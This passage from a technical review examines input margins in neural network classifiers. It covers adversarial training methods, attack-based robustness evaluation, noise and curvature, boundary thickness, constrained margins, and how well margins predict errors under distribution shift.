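| Along the clean input (2, 1) | (3.45, 4.22) | 11.12 | 2.04 |
| Along the boundary point (0.8, −0.6) | (3.4, 3.7) | 10.5 | 2.09 |

Training on the clean input raises the logit margin more, but much of the increase comes from making w longer. Training on the boundary point mostly turns w, which moves the boundary away from the input.

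For a deep network, the method processes each correctly classified training image as follows:

1. Attack the image with projected gradient descent (PGD), using the distance stored for that image on the previous pass as the perturbation size.
2. If the class changes, search back along the same line for the boundary. Otherwise search further out along it.
3. Store the distance to the boundary point as the new estimate of the margin.
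4. If the distance is below d_max, train on the boundary point, and also on the clean image with half the weight.

The search follows a single line, so it can miss a nearer boundary point. The clean image is included because, without it, the loss became so flat around the training images that PGD had trouble finding the boundary at all.

Ordinary adversarial training attacks every image with the same perturbation size ε. Ding and colleagues show that a successful training step raises a lower bound on the margin if ε is smaller than the margin, and an upper bound if ε is larger. Raising an upper bound may not increase the margin. For example, if the boundary is at distance 1 from an image and training reduces the loss at distance 5, the boundary can stay where it is or move closer.

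They looked for this effect by tracking the ℓ2 margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images. At the end of adversarial training with ε = 2.5, 37.8% of the images had an estimated margin below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA training with a cap of 3. Adversarial training had also pushed the margins of some other images above 2.5. In ℓ∞, adversarial training at 24/255 failed, with a clean accuracy of 10.9%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. When they increased ε from zero to 24/255 over the first 50 epochs, clean accuracy was 58.4% and robust accuracy at 8/255 was 41.1%. One would expect this improvement if the failure came from attacking far beyond the current margins.

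The next table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results in ℓ∞. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training with separate terms for accuracy and for stability under attack. The last column approximates the average margin by the area under each curve up to 32/255, calculated here from the published accuracies at nine perturbation sizes.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 | Approximate average margin |
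|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, ε = 8/255 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 1.6% | 8.1/255 |
| Adversarial, ε = 16/255 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 22.7% | 7.0% | 8.8/255 |
| MMA, cap 32/255 | 84.4% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 18.9% | 4.8% | 8.9/255 |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% | 18.2% | 3.6% | 9.3/255 |

The second and third networks are a real but milder example of the pattern in models A and B. Their average margins are almost equal, but the MMA network is ahead by nearly 7 points at 4/255 and behind by nearly 4 at 16/255. MMA training has a clear practical advantage over ordinary adversarial training here, because a very large cap in MMA did little harm, whereas a very large ε in adversarial training ruined the network. However, TRADES produces the largest average margin, although it does not optimize the margin directly.

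Cross-entropy falls when a network scales up its logits, so training can bring the loss close to zero before the boundary has moved far. To counter this, Liu and Chan (2022), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness from the Perspective of Effective Margin Regularization*, penalise the norm of the network's effective weights. They report higher robustness when they add this penalty to either standard or adversarial training. The penalty removes the incentive to rescale but doesn't locate the boundary, so measuring how much the margins have grown still requires an attack.

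### MMA networks under a stronger evaluation

Ding and colleagues tested their ℓ∞ networks thoroughly by the standards of the time. For each CIFAR-10 image and perturbation size, they combined 320 PGD attacks, ten on the network itself and the rest transferred from 31 other networks. They also ran a gradient-free attack on 100 images and found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed.

This was still too optimistic. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, includes three MMA networks. It doesn't cover the large-margin loss or Wu and Yu's method, and it predates effective margin regularisation.

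| MMA network | Size | Reported robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 47.18% | 41.44% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 66.18% | 66.09% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 92.59% | 91.40% |

The drop of 5.74 points in the first row puts the MMA network behind a network from the original work on PGD adversarial training. That network's reported robust accuracy was 47.04%, just below the MMA network's, but it kept 44.04% under AutoAttack, 2.6 points more than the MMA network. MMA's ℓ2 result barely changed, so weak attacks do not fully explain the method's gains. Many defences did far worse, with 13 of the 49 networks in the comparison losing more than 10 points and eight losing more than 30.

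The earlier evaluation lacked attacks aimed at different parts of the decision boundary, and a few of these were more informative than hundreds of similar attempts. On the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ network, an improved PGD attack that maximises cross-entropy left 50.12% of images correctly classified. A version that targets each of the nine wrong classes in turn left 41.74%. This version optimises a ratio of two logit differences, so rescaling the network can't weaken it. FAB left 47.18% in its untargeted form and 42.47% when aimed at particular classes.

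This affects the measured margins as well as the headline accuracy. For nearly 5% of the images, untargeted FAB gives a margin above 8/255 when the true margin is at most 8/255. The network's robust accuracy matches that of DI0, one of the two networks with weak margin consistency, so it appears to be the same network. Inaccurate distances may therefore explain part of that weakness.

### Robust accuracy and the robust generalisation gap

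Many studies of margins try to predict the robust generalisation gap, which is robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on the test set. Networks that are equally robust on new images can have different gaps. If two networks both have 50% robust accuracy on the test set, but one has 100% on the training set and the other has 60%, their gaps are 50 and 10 points. A standard network with 0% robust accuracy on both sets has a gap of zero.

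Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) made the largest comparison, in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*. They trained 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks, varying eight choices such as the architecture, the training method, the batch size and whether to stop early. For each network they calculated a range of measures on the training images, then checked how well each measure ranked the networks by gap and by test robust accuracy. Attacked images here are perturbed by ten steps of PGD with an ℓ∞ size of 8/255, and robustness is measured with the same attack. The table gives Kendall correlations across all the networks.

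| Measure on training images | With the gap | With test robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability margin, attacked images | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Average probability margin, clean images | 0.24 | −0.14 |
| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | 0.32 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Size of the loss gradient at clean images | −0.42 | −0.17 |
| Sharpness on clean images | −0.07 | 0.18 |

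The probability margin is the true class's probability minus the highest probability of any other class. It is related to the signed logit margin, but it isn't a distance in input space. Boundary thickness is closer to a distance. It is the length of the part of the line from an image to an adversarial example where the difference between the two classes' probabilities stays between 0 and 0.75.

Networks with larger probability margins on attacked training images tend to have both higher test robust accuracy and a larger gap between training and test robust accuracy. Both are low for a network that has learned no robustness, and as training improves robustness on the training set, test robustness rises more slowly. In this study, test robustness never exceeded 65%, even though some networks reached 100% in training. The probability margin on an attacked image is positive exactly when the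 network withstands the attack, so the average margin largely tracks training robustness. Since the gap is calculated from training robustness, part of the correlation of 0.79 follows from how the margin and the gap are defined.

The measured correlation between margin and gap in this result is positive, although Kim and colleagues summarise it as negative and *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) repeats their description. The negative correlation, −0.78, is between the gap and cross-entropy on the attacked images, which falls as the margins grow. The practical warning still holds. Networks with the highest test robustness had an average cross-entropy between 0.5 and 1.0 on attacked training images, and those that fitted the attacked images more closely did worse on new ones.

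The average probability margin on clean images is almost useless for ranking networks by robust accuracy, with a correlation of −0.14. This fits the earlier finding that adversarial training makes logit margins smaller. Kim and colleagues also tried a measure closer to the minimum margin, 1/γ², where γ is the 10th percentile of the probability margins. On attacked images, its correlation with test robust accuracy was 0.61. However, squaring discards the sign of γ, so a network that fails on the 10th-percentile image with γ = −0.5 gets the same value, 4, as one that withstands the attack with γ = 0.5. The positive correlation therefore doesn't establish that smaller margins are better.

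One of the flatness measures has a similar flaw. It is the reciprocal of the largest Gaussian noise on the weights that raises the error rate by less than 10 percentage points. On attacked images, its correlation with test robust accuracy is 0.61, which would suggest that networks that tolerate less weight noise are more robust. But a standard network already misclassifies nearly every attacked image, so its error can hardly rise and it appears to tolerate almost any noise. Kim and colleagues say that this measure correlates with the gap because it separates robust networks from non-robust ones.

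The strength of a correlation also depends on which networks are compared. Across batch sizes, the correlation between the attacked probability margin and the gap was stable at 0.79. When Kim and colleagues compared only networks that shared a training method, it averaged 0.59 and varied a lot between methods. Boundary thickness had no overall correlation with the gap, but correlated strongly with it among networks from ordinary adversarial training. A measure can therefore work well for tuning one method but fail for choosing between methods.

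Test robust accuracy was much harder to predict than the gap between training and test robust accuracy. Kim and colleagues fitted linear regressions that combined cross-entropy on attacked training images with one other measure at a time. These regressions explained 86% to 91% of the variation in the gap, but only 4% to 48% of the variation in test robust accuracy (24% when the other measure was the attacked probability margin). Margins on training images can establish how robust a network is on those images, but finding out how much robustness it loses on new images requires testing it on them.

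These results come from a ten-step attack, because running AutoAttack on all the networks would have taken at least a year on six processors. To check the ten-step attack, the researchers compared it with AutoAttack on 30 public CIFAR-10 networks. The gaps under the two attacks were almost linearly related, except for two networks, one of which was the MMA network. The ten-step attack is therefore adequate for most of these networks but misleading for a few, and it is hard to know which.

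### Margin-drop coordinates: when a weak attack misleads

Huang and colleagues address that difficulty for standard vision encoders, networks that turn an image into features. They froze 42 pretrained encoders and trained a linear classifier on each one's features to recognise 100 ImageNet classes. They then attacked 994 images at an ℓ2 size of 0.25, first with 10 steps of PGD and then with 200, using five restarts for each of two step sizes. Survival is the share of correctly classified images whose true-class logit stays above the logit of the original runner-up.

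ViT-B/16, a widely used transformer, had 60.1% survival after 10 attack steps and 8.4% after 200. Survival for DINO ViT-S/16, another transformer, fell by only 2.0 points. The networks and the images' input margins stayed the same, so ViT-B/16 had higher survival at 10 steps because the attack had not yet found most of its nearby boundary points.

The study splits the outcome for each image into parts that a short attack already records. Let M be the clean logit margin between the true class and its runner-up, and let L be the largest drop in that margin that the gradient at the clean image predicts for the allowed perturbation size. In ℓ2, L is ε times the length of the gradient. Dividing everything by L gives three coordinates:

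- Slack, λ = M/L, is the clean margin. It equals the first-order estimate of the input margin divided by ε.
- Shortfall, κ, is how much less a single gradient step lowers the margin than the gradient predicted.
- Drift, ρ, is how much further the iterative attack lowers the margin than the single step did.

The margin left after the attack, in units of L, is then

λ + κ − 1 − ρ,

and the image survives if this is positive.

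Suppose an image has M = 6 and L = 4. One step lowers the margin by 1, ten steps lower it by 5, and 200 steps lower it by 7. Slack is 1.5 and shortfall is (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75. Drift is (5 − 1)/4 = 1 after ten steps and (7 − 1)/4 = 1.5 after 200. The remaining margin, divided by L, is 0.25 after ten steps, so the image is still classified correctly, and −0.25 after 200, so it is misclassified. Slack and shortfall are the same in both evaluations, so the different outcomes are due to drift.

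Huang and colleagues then asked what in the short evaluation predicts collapse, their term for the fall in survival between 10 and 200 steps. They computed Spearman rank correlations across the 42 encoders, using each encoder's median for the coordinates.

| Result of the 10-step evaluation | Correlation with collapse |
|---|---|
| Survival | −0.006 |
| Slack | −0.020 |
| Drift minus shortfall | −0.013 |
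| Extra drop beyond one step, not divided by L | 0.580 |
| Drift | 0.811 |

Drift helps predict how far an encoder's survival rate under the short attack will fall if the attack is run for longer, but the survival rate itself and the first-order estimate of the encoder's input margins do not. A large drift means that the attack gained a lot by leaving the initial gradient direction, which suggests that the surface is curved and ten steps may not be enough.

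Shortfall can hide this problem. If the single step produces a smaller drop than predicted and the later steps make up the difference, the total drop can match the original prediction, as it would in a nearly linear network. DINO ViT-S/16 and SwinV2-Tiny differ by only 0.02 in drift minus shortfall, but their drifts differ by 0.59 and their collapses by 37.4 points. The same holds for individual images. In one encoder, among images with similar slack and similar total drops, 91.7% of those with low drift and low shortfall survived 200 steps, compared with 33.3% of those with high drift and high shortfall.

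The correlation held up on 11 further encoders (0.882) and with an ℓ∞ attack (0.819). Extending the attack from 200 to 500 steps barely changed the ranking of collapses (correlation 0.996). But many of the 42 encoders are closely related, and an interval that allows for this runs from 0.423 to 0.945, so it is clearer that the relationship exists than how strong it is.

The intended use is to decide which models need a longer evaluation. Of the 42 encoders, 17 lost at least 20 points. If an operator could run the long attack on only 11 encoders, choosing those with the highest drift would find 11 of the 17, choosing those with the highest short-attack survival would find five, and choosing at random would find between four and five on average.

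Drift predicts how much a weak evaluation overstates robustness, but it doesn't predict robustness itself. An encoder whose accuracy falls from 90% to 60% has a collapse of 30 points, and one that falls from 20% to 18% has a collapse of 2, but the first is still far more robust. An encoder that fails on every image after ten steps can't collapse, because it has no accuracy left to lose. Ranking models by robustness therefore still requires the result of the strong attack.

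The coordinates can also show why a repair works. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two encoders with two methods. One makes the network more linear near each image, and the other penalises drift and is meant to preserve slack.

| Encoder and method | Change in slack | Change in drift | Change in survival after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, more linear | +0.079 | −0.491 | +27.9 points |
| ViT-B/16, drift and slack | +0.400 | −0.337 | +33.3 points |
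| Swin-B, more linear | −0.601 | −1.015 | +7.5 points |
| Swin-B, drift and slack | +0.003 | −0.541 | +25.7 points |

On Swin-B, the first method reduced drift nearly twice as much as the second but also reduced slack, so it gained much less. Even after the better repair, ViT-B/16 lost 35.2 points between 10 and 200 steps, compared with 52.9 before the repair, so survival after 50 steps probably overstates the final benefit.

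It's unclear how well drift would work on networks built to resist attacks. None of the study's four adversarially trained encoders lost any survival between 10 and 200 steps. Their slack was 4.27 to 39.18 higher than that of matching standard encoders, so the boundary was probably out of reach for most images at this small perturbation size. A test at the larger sizes people usually use to compare such networks would show whether drift could have flagged a case like the MMA network, where the weaker attacks lacked a choice of target class.

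## Random noise and directions other than the worst one

The input margin is the shortest distance from an input to the decision boundary. An attacker looks for the direction in which the boundary is closest, but sensor noise, typing errors and ordinary differences between photographs move the input in that direction only by chance. Their effect depends on how far away the boundary is in other directions.

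### Gaussian noise and a flat boundary

Suppose an input lies at ℓ2 distance d from a flat boundary, and we add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each of its n coordinates. As with randomised smoothing, only the noise's component towards the boundary affects the decision. The noise has the same spread in every direction, so this component is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The decision flips if the component exceeds d, which happens with probability Φ(−d/σ).

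For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, with d = 1 and σ = 0.5, the noise has a length of about σ√n = 0.5 × 55.4, or 28, which is 28 times the distance to the boundary. Yet it flips the decision in only Φ(−2), or 2.3%, of draws. Doubling σ raises the share to 15.9%. More noise cannot raise it above 50%, because the noise component perpendicular to the boundary points away from it half the time.

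The input margin therefore ranks inputs exactly by how rarely noise flips them when there is one flat boundary, but it may not when there are several. For example, an input midway between two parallel boundaries, each at distance 1, flips in 4.6% of draws, twice as often as an input with the same margin and only one boundary nearby.

### A random direction against the worst one

The same geometry gives the distance to the boundary along a random direction. If that direction makes an angle θ with the shortest path to the boundary, whose length is the input margin d, the distance is d/|cos θ|. In n dimensions |cos θ| is typically about 1/√n, so the distance is on the order of d√n, or about 55 for d = 1 and n = 3,072.

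*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves this relation for linear classifiers and for classifiers with nearly flat boundaries. It also shows that when an attacker can choose the worst direction within a random subspace of m dimensions, the smallest change that works is about √(n/m) times the input margin. An attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times the input margin, which may still be invisible in a photograph.

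Their experiments fit the formula closely. On four image networks, using subspaces with a hundredth of the input's dimensions, the measured distances averaged between 1.04 and 1.10 times the prediction. The measured distances and the worst-case distances used in the prediction both came from a search similar to DeepFool, which often overestimates, so the ratio is reliable only if the search overestimates both by about the same factor.

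The experiments didn't include single random directions, where the theorem is also much weaker. For a linear classifier with two classes, it guarantees only that the distance is between 0.31 and 33 times √n·d with a probability of at least 70%.

### From errors in noise to nearby errors

The Gaussian formula also gives the distance to a flat boundary from the error rate in noise. If noise of standard deviation σ causes errors at a rate μ below one half, the distance is −σΦ⁻¹(μ). Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) use this in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* to argue that adversarial examples can be explained without a strange boundary. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.5 from the original, more than 20 times as far.

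To test the argument, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies of each image, and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. They tested networks with ordinary training, training on noisy images and adversarial training. Most results, plotted as medians over groups of 50 images, lay close to the line predicted for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network departed from the line most, and the errors PGD found for it were further away than its error rate in noise implied.

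Individual images can depart from it much further. When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the classifier labeled it "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws. If the boundary with that class were flat, this rate would put it at a distance of 0.25. An attack aimed at that class succeeded at a distance of 0.19, but an untargeted attack reached a different class at 0.024. The error rate for one wrong class is therefore an unreliable way to estimate the distance to the nearest boundary.

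Noise tests are useful for detecting defences that only make gradients uninformative, because the tests don't use gradients. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. But failing this test doesn't prove that a defence is useless. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small ℓ∞ changes, yet its accuracy in noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network appears to round pixels to black or white, which removes small changes but makes the network highly nonlinear.

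Larger margins also don't protect against every kind of corruption. On a CIFAR-10 benchmark of noise, blur, weather and other effects, adversarial training raised average accuracy from 76.3% to 80.9%, and training with mild Gaussian noise raised it to 81.2%. But under the most severe loss of contrast, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%, and noise training lowered it to 19.4%.

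### What a curved boundary changes

The flat formulas hold only if the boundary stays nearly flat out to the length of the noise, which is much further than the margin. Suppose the nearest boundary point is at distance 1, and the boundary bends towards the input in every direction, like the inside of a sphere of radius 384. Within a distance of 1 from that point, the bend moves the boundary by only about 0.001. But noise with σ = 0.5 moves the input about 28 units sideways, where the bend brings the boundary 28²/(2 × 384), or about 1, closer. The noise then flips the decision in half of all draws, compared with 2.3% for a flat boundary. If the boundary bends away by the same amount, the share falls to 0.003%.

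Bends in opposite directions can cancel out. If the boundary bends towards the input along half the directions and equally strongly away from it along the other half, the share returns to about 2.3%. Paiton and colleagues found both kinds of bend around every image they examined, which may help explain why the flat formula works as well as it does.

Fawzi and colleagues' theorem for curved boundaries doesn't rely on such cancellation, so its condition is strict. For one random direction in 3,072 dimensions, the radius of curvature must be more than 15,000 times the input margin. Fawzi and colleagues estimate from two-dimensional slices of real boundaries that the condition can hold for subspaces with a thousandth as many dimensions as the input. On ImageNet that is more than 100 dimensions, so the estimate doesn't cover a single random direction. The relation could still hold for one direction,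 since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

When the decision boundary is curved, errors in noise also do not imply errors near the clean image. Suppose a network correctly classifies everything within a distance of 28.5 from a CIFAR-10 image and misclassifies everything beyond it. Noise with σ = 0.5 moves the image beyond that distance in about 1% of draws, so the formula for a flat boundary gives a distance of 1.16 to the nearest error, although the true margin is 28.5.

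Ford and colleagues prove a bound on the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error, and it holds for any boundary. If the error rate in noise is μ, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that this distance is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), with equality for flat boundaries. In the example, a typical noisy copy is about 0.8 from the edge of the ball, within the bound of 1.16. The theorem proves that noisy images have errors nearby, but the evidence for the claim about clean images is experimental.

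### Random changes to a language model's prompt

The effect of curvature can also be described as a shift in the average score. In the example with radius 384, the score is 1 minus the movement towards the boundary and minus the bend, so it equals 1 on the clean input but averages zero under noise. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, call such a shift perturbation-induced bias and identify it as a major cause of errors when a prompt's wording or format changes but its meaning stays the same.

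Suppose a model answers "yes" when a score is positive, and the clean prompt has a score of 2. Random changes to the prompt give the score a roughly Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 0.5. If the average stays at 2, about 0.003% of the changes flip the answer. If the changes also lower the average to 0.5, 16% of them flip it, even though the clean margin is still 2.

Adding a constant to the score can sometimes repair this. If the changes lower every score by 1.5, adding 1.5 restores the original averages, but if they push positive scores down and negative scores up, no single constant can correct both.

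Zhou and colleagues tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on classification tasks, using up to 200 variants of each prompt with different formatting, typing errors or invisible characters. In some cases the shift reduced accuracy and a constant could help, in others a constant couldn't help, and in a few the changes improved accuracy. Their main experiments kept only tasks where accuracy fell by more than 1%, so those results don't measure how common harmful shifts are.

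They also derive a guarantee. If each of n coordinates moves independently by at most c, then with probability at least 1 − φ the scores of all m inputs move by less than

C + cγ√(2n ln(2m/φ)),

where C limits the average shift and γ is the score's Lipschitz constant. If γ refers to ℓ2 changes, this is weaker than the ordinary worst-case bound. No such change is longer than c√n, so none can move the score by more than cγ√n.

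It still makes sense to focus on the average, because under Gaussian noise a score with ℓ2 Lipschitz constant γ differs from its average by more than 3γσ in at most 2.2% of draws, regardless of n. When γσ is small compared with the clean margin, flips can be common only if the noise shifts the average.

### Boundary thickness

Some researchers measure the region around the boundary instead of the shortest path to it. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, introduced boundary thickness, one of the measures that Kim and colleagues later compared. Take an image x of predicted class i and an adversarial example x′ of class j, and let g be the probability of i minus the probability of j. The thickness is the average, over many such pairs, of

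‖x − x′‖₂ × (the share of the line from x to x′ on which α < g < β).

Yang and colleagues set α = 0 and β = 0.75. Thickness generalises the input margin in the sense that the two are equal when α = 0, β = 1 and x′ is the boundary point nearest to x, because the whole line from x to x′ then counts.

With β at 0.75, however, thickness depends on the scale of the logits. For the linear classifier with w = (3, 4), the lead in probability reaches 0.75 at a score of log 7, or 1.95, so the thickness is 1.95/5 = 0.39. Multiplying w by ten makes the classifier more confident and reduces the thickness to 0.039 without changing any input margin, so a thin boundary can result from high confidence alone.

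Yang and colleagues trained several CIFAR-10 architectures without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), with weight decay, and with mixup, which trains on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportion. Boundary thickness increased in that order, and so did accuracy on images with 15 types of corruption. But weight decay and blended labels both discourage extreme confidence, so they could thicken the boundary without moving it. Three training methods are also too few to separate the effect of thickness on accuracy from the methods' other effects.

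The team then added images of pure noise to mixup and gave them their own class. This thickened the boundary further and raised accuracy on corrupted images from 78.5% to 83.6% on CIFAR-10, and from 51.3% to 52.5% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 6.1 on CIFAR-100. Training on noise might improve accuracy on noisy images regardless of its effect on thickness, so the gain isn't clear evidence that the thicker boundary caused it.

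Yang and colleagues found that thickness distinguished more robust adversarially trained networks from less robust ones, while the average margin didn't. They approximated that margin along the direction of an attack, so the result is a reason to distrust this average, but not accurate margins for individual images.

### Constrained margins and ordinary test accuracy

Generalisation usually means accuracy on new data of the same kind as the training data. Mouton distinguishes it from performance under attack or on data of a different kind. The distinction matters because new photographs differ from the training photographs mainly in directions in which photographs already vary, whereas an attacker can change a photograph in any direction.

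Two linear classifiers with weights (1, 10) and (2, 0) both give an input a score of 1. Their ℓ2 input margins are 0.10 and 0.50, so the second is harder to attack. If real data vary only in the first coordinate, the distances to the boundary along that coordinate are 1 and 0.50, so ordinary variation is less likely to carry the input across the first classifier's boundary.

In *Input margins can predict generalization too*, Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) apply this idea to deep networks. They find the principal components of the training data, which are the perpendicular directions that account for the most variation, and keep the first three to eight. The constrained margin is the distance from an input to the nearest boundary point reachable by moving only along these directions. They estimate it with a version of DeepFool that projects each gradient onto the chosen directions, takes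 small steps and keeps pixel values within their valid range.

They tested it on 550 networks from a public competition on predicting generalisation. The networks form eight groups, called tasks, and all have a training loss near zero. For each network, they averaged the margins of up to 5,000 correctly classified training images. They then compared the networks' ranking by average margin with their ranking by test accuracy. The table gives the Kendall correlations between the two rankings for some of the tasks.

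| Task | Ordinary input margin | Constrained margin |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, without augmentation | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Flowers | −0.14 | 0.80 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | −0.12 | 0.60 |
| CINIC-10, without batch normalisation | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 0.24 | 0.66 |

The ordinary margins are first-order estimates, which predicted test accuracy better than iterative estimates did. On the four tasks not used to develop the method, the averages were 0.06 for ordinary margins and 0.68 for constrained ones. This is strong evidence that the choice of directions matters.

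A further experiment by Mouton and colleagues supports the same explanation. They measured margins in blocks of ten components and found that later blocks, which account for less variation, predicted test accuracy less well. On CIFAR-10 the correlation eventually became negative. The boundary was also much closer in the later directions, up to about the thousandth component, which suggests that attacks exploit directions in which real images vary little.

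Constrained margin is less reliable for comparing a shallow network with a deep one, because its relationship to accuracy can differ with depth. It also did no better than the ordinary margin on one task, and the researchers couldn't identify why. A high constrained margin is no evidence of adversarial robustness, since it is measured along only a small fraction of the directions an attacker could use.

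### Corrupted training examples

An average over training images also depends on which images the training set contains. Theunissen and colleagues trained networks of 11 sizes on three versions each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. One version was clean, one had wrong labels on some images, and one replaced some images with Gaussian noise but kept their labels. In each corrupted version, the corruption affected 20% of the images for MNIST and 10% for CIFAR-10.

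The wrong labels clearly reduced the margins of the correctly labelled images, whereas the noise images barely affected the margins of the clean ones. This is probably because a boundary must pass between any two training images that the network assigns to different classes, so an image's margin can't exceed its distance to the nearest image with a different label. Changing the label of a close neighbour can lower this limit sharply. In the largest MNIST networks, the clean and mislabelled images with the smallest margins tended to lie close together. The pattern was less clear on CIFAR-10.

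The noise images themselves had small margins, even on MNIST, where they were far from every other image. Theunissen and colleagues speculate that training puts little pressure on the boundary to move further from such isolated examples. On MNIST, the noise images did little harm to accuracy on new data, but wrong labels lowered it considerably.

A low average margin can come from examples that hardly affect test accuracy. If 80% of a training set is clean images with a margin of 2 and 20% is noise images with a margin of 0.5, the average is 1.7. A network trained only on the clean images could have an average of 2 and classify new images no better. Average training margins are comparable between networks only when their training sets contain similar shares of such examples.

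## Distribution shift: what margins predict on new kinds of data

Data from a new camera, hospital or year can differ from the training data in ways that neither an attacker nor random noise would produce. An operator with such data, usually unlabelled, may want to predict which inputs the classifier will get wrong, estimate its overall accuracy on the new data, or detect inputs that belong to none of the training classes. A margin that helps with one of these tasks can fail at another.

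A classifier's margin against small changes may not predict how it handles distribution shift, partly because a shift can move an input much further than its margin. Kalita and Singh measured how far several mild changes move an image in ℓ2 distance, at the size the network receives. Rotating photographs of outdoor scenes by 2° moved them by 50.9 on average, about 200 times the attack size of 0.25 at which Huang and colleagues flipped most of ViT-B/16's correct decisions. The rotation changed only 5.2% of predictions by ordinary convolutional networks. Moving an image further doesn't always change more predictions. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression moved images about half as far as brightening did (9.3 against 19.1) but flipped 21.7% of predictions, compared with 2.8% for brightening.

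A shift can also change the correct label for an input. Suppose a bank's classifier uses an applicant's income to predict whether a loan will be repaid, and a recession makes people at every income more likely to default. Each applicant's score and margins stay the same, but more of the predictions are now wrong.

### Finding errors by testing consistency

Kalita and Singh tested the idea that a prediction is suspect if harmless changes to the input alter it. They applied six changes to each image: a 2° rotation, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint Gaussian noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score averages two quantities, the share of changes that keep the predicted class the same and 1 minus the average change in the top probability. If five of the six changes keep the class the same and the top probability moves by 0.06 on average, the score is (0.833 +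 0.94)/2, or 0.887.

The 201 evaluations on clean data used three random seeds for each configuration. The table gives the average AUROC for separating correct predictions from mistakes. "Frozen" networks have pretrained features and a newly trained final layer.

| Networks (evaluations) | Maximum probability | Logit margin | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional (48) | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 |
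| Frozen transformers (36) | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 |
| Trained fully on CIFAR-10 (42) | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 |
| Mixed set of 13 architectures (39) | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 |
| Ensembles of five final layers (36) | 0.854 | – | 0.786 |

The consistency score did worse than the maximum probability in every family. For the frozen convolutional networks, it was worse by 0.057 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073) and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

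The flip inequality suggests why. Whether a change flips a prediction depends on the logit margin and on how far the logits move, and the clean output already contains the margin. Consistency can therefore add information only if the logits of wrong predictions move differently from those of right ones with the same clean output. Kalita and Singh checked this by grouping images with similar margins. Within the groups, the size of the movement separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance.

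The margin remained useful when the images were corrupted. In Kalita and Singh's corruption test on the frozen CIFAR-10 networks, its AUROC fell from 0.883 on clean images to 0.807 on images with six kinds of corruption, compared with 0.815 for the maximum probability and 0.737 for consistency. Liang and colleagues, however, report that their two margin-based scores reject likely errors more reliably than existing scores when the test data include both shifted inputs and unknown classes. Kalita and Singh's test had no unknown classes, which may be one reason they found no such advantage.

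### Where consistency helps

Consistency did better than the logit margin where the shift had inflated the network's confidence. On a standard benchmark of 19 corruptions, its AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher on the four types of noise, where average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.38, but about 0.04 lower on blur. Blurring the image was the most informative single test, with an AUROC of 0.878 against 0.753 for the logit margin. Blur removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise.

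An operator who knows the new images are noisy could use this. Kalita and Singh trained a simple model to combine consistency with confidence, then tested the model on noisy images to see whether a system could learn when to rely on consistency.

| Labelled data used to train the combination | Gain in AUROC on noisy images over confidence alone |
|---|---|
| The same corruption | 0.13 |
| All other corruptions, including other types of noise | 0.067 |
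| Clean images only | 0.009 |
| Other families of corruption, with no noise | 0.002 |

The gain almost disappeared unless the training data included noise. When blur was the unseen family, adding consistency lowered the AUROC by 0.046. The benefit therefore depends on having labelled examples of a similar shift, which an operator facing a new shift usually lacks.

Adversarial inputs are the other exception. For telling attacked CIFAR-10 images from clean ones at an ℓ∞ size of 2/255, consistency had an AUROC of 0.83. The maximum probability had an AUROC of only 0.37, below 0.5 because attacked images usually had higher confidence than clean ones. The distance that the six changes moved the network's last-layer features was a better detector than consistency, with an AUROC of 0.91.

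Kalita and Singh then attacked four networks with a method designed to make the wrong prediction stable as well. With a heavy weight on stability, attacked images looked more consistent than clean ones, but at most 9% of the attacks changed the prediction. They conclude that an attacker can rarely produce a wrong prediction that is also stable. With a moderate weight, however, 86% of attacks at 8/255 succeeded, and the detector's AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

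### Stable predictions that are wrong

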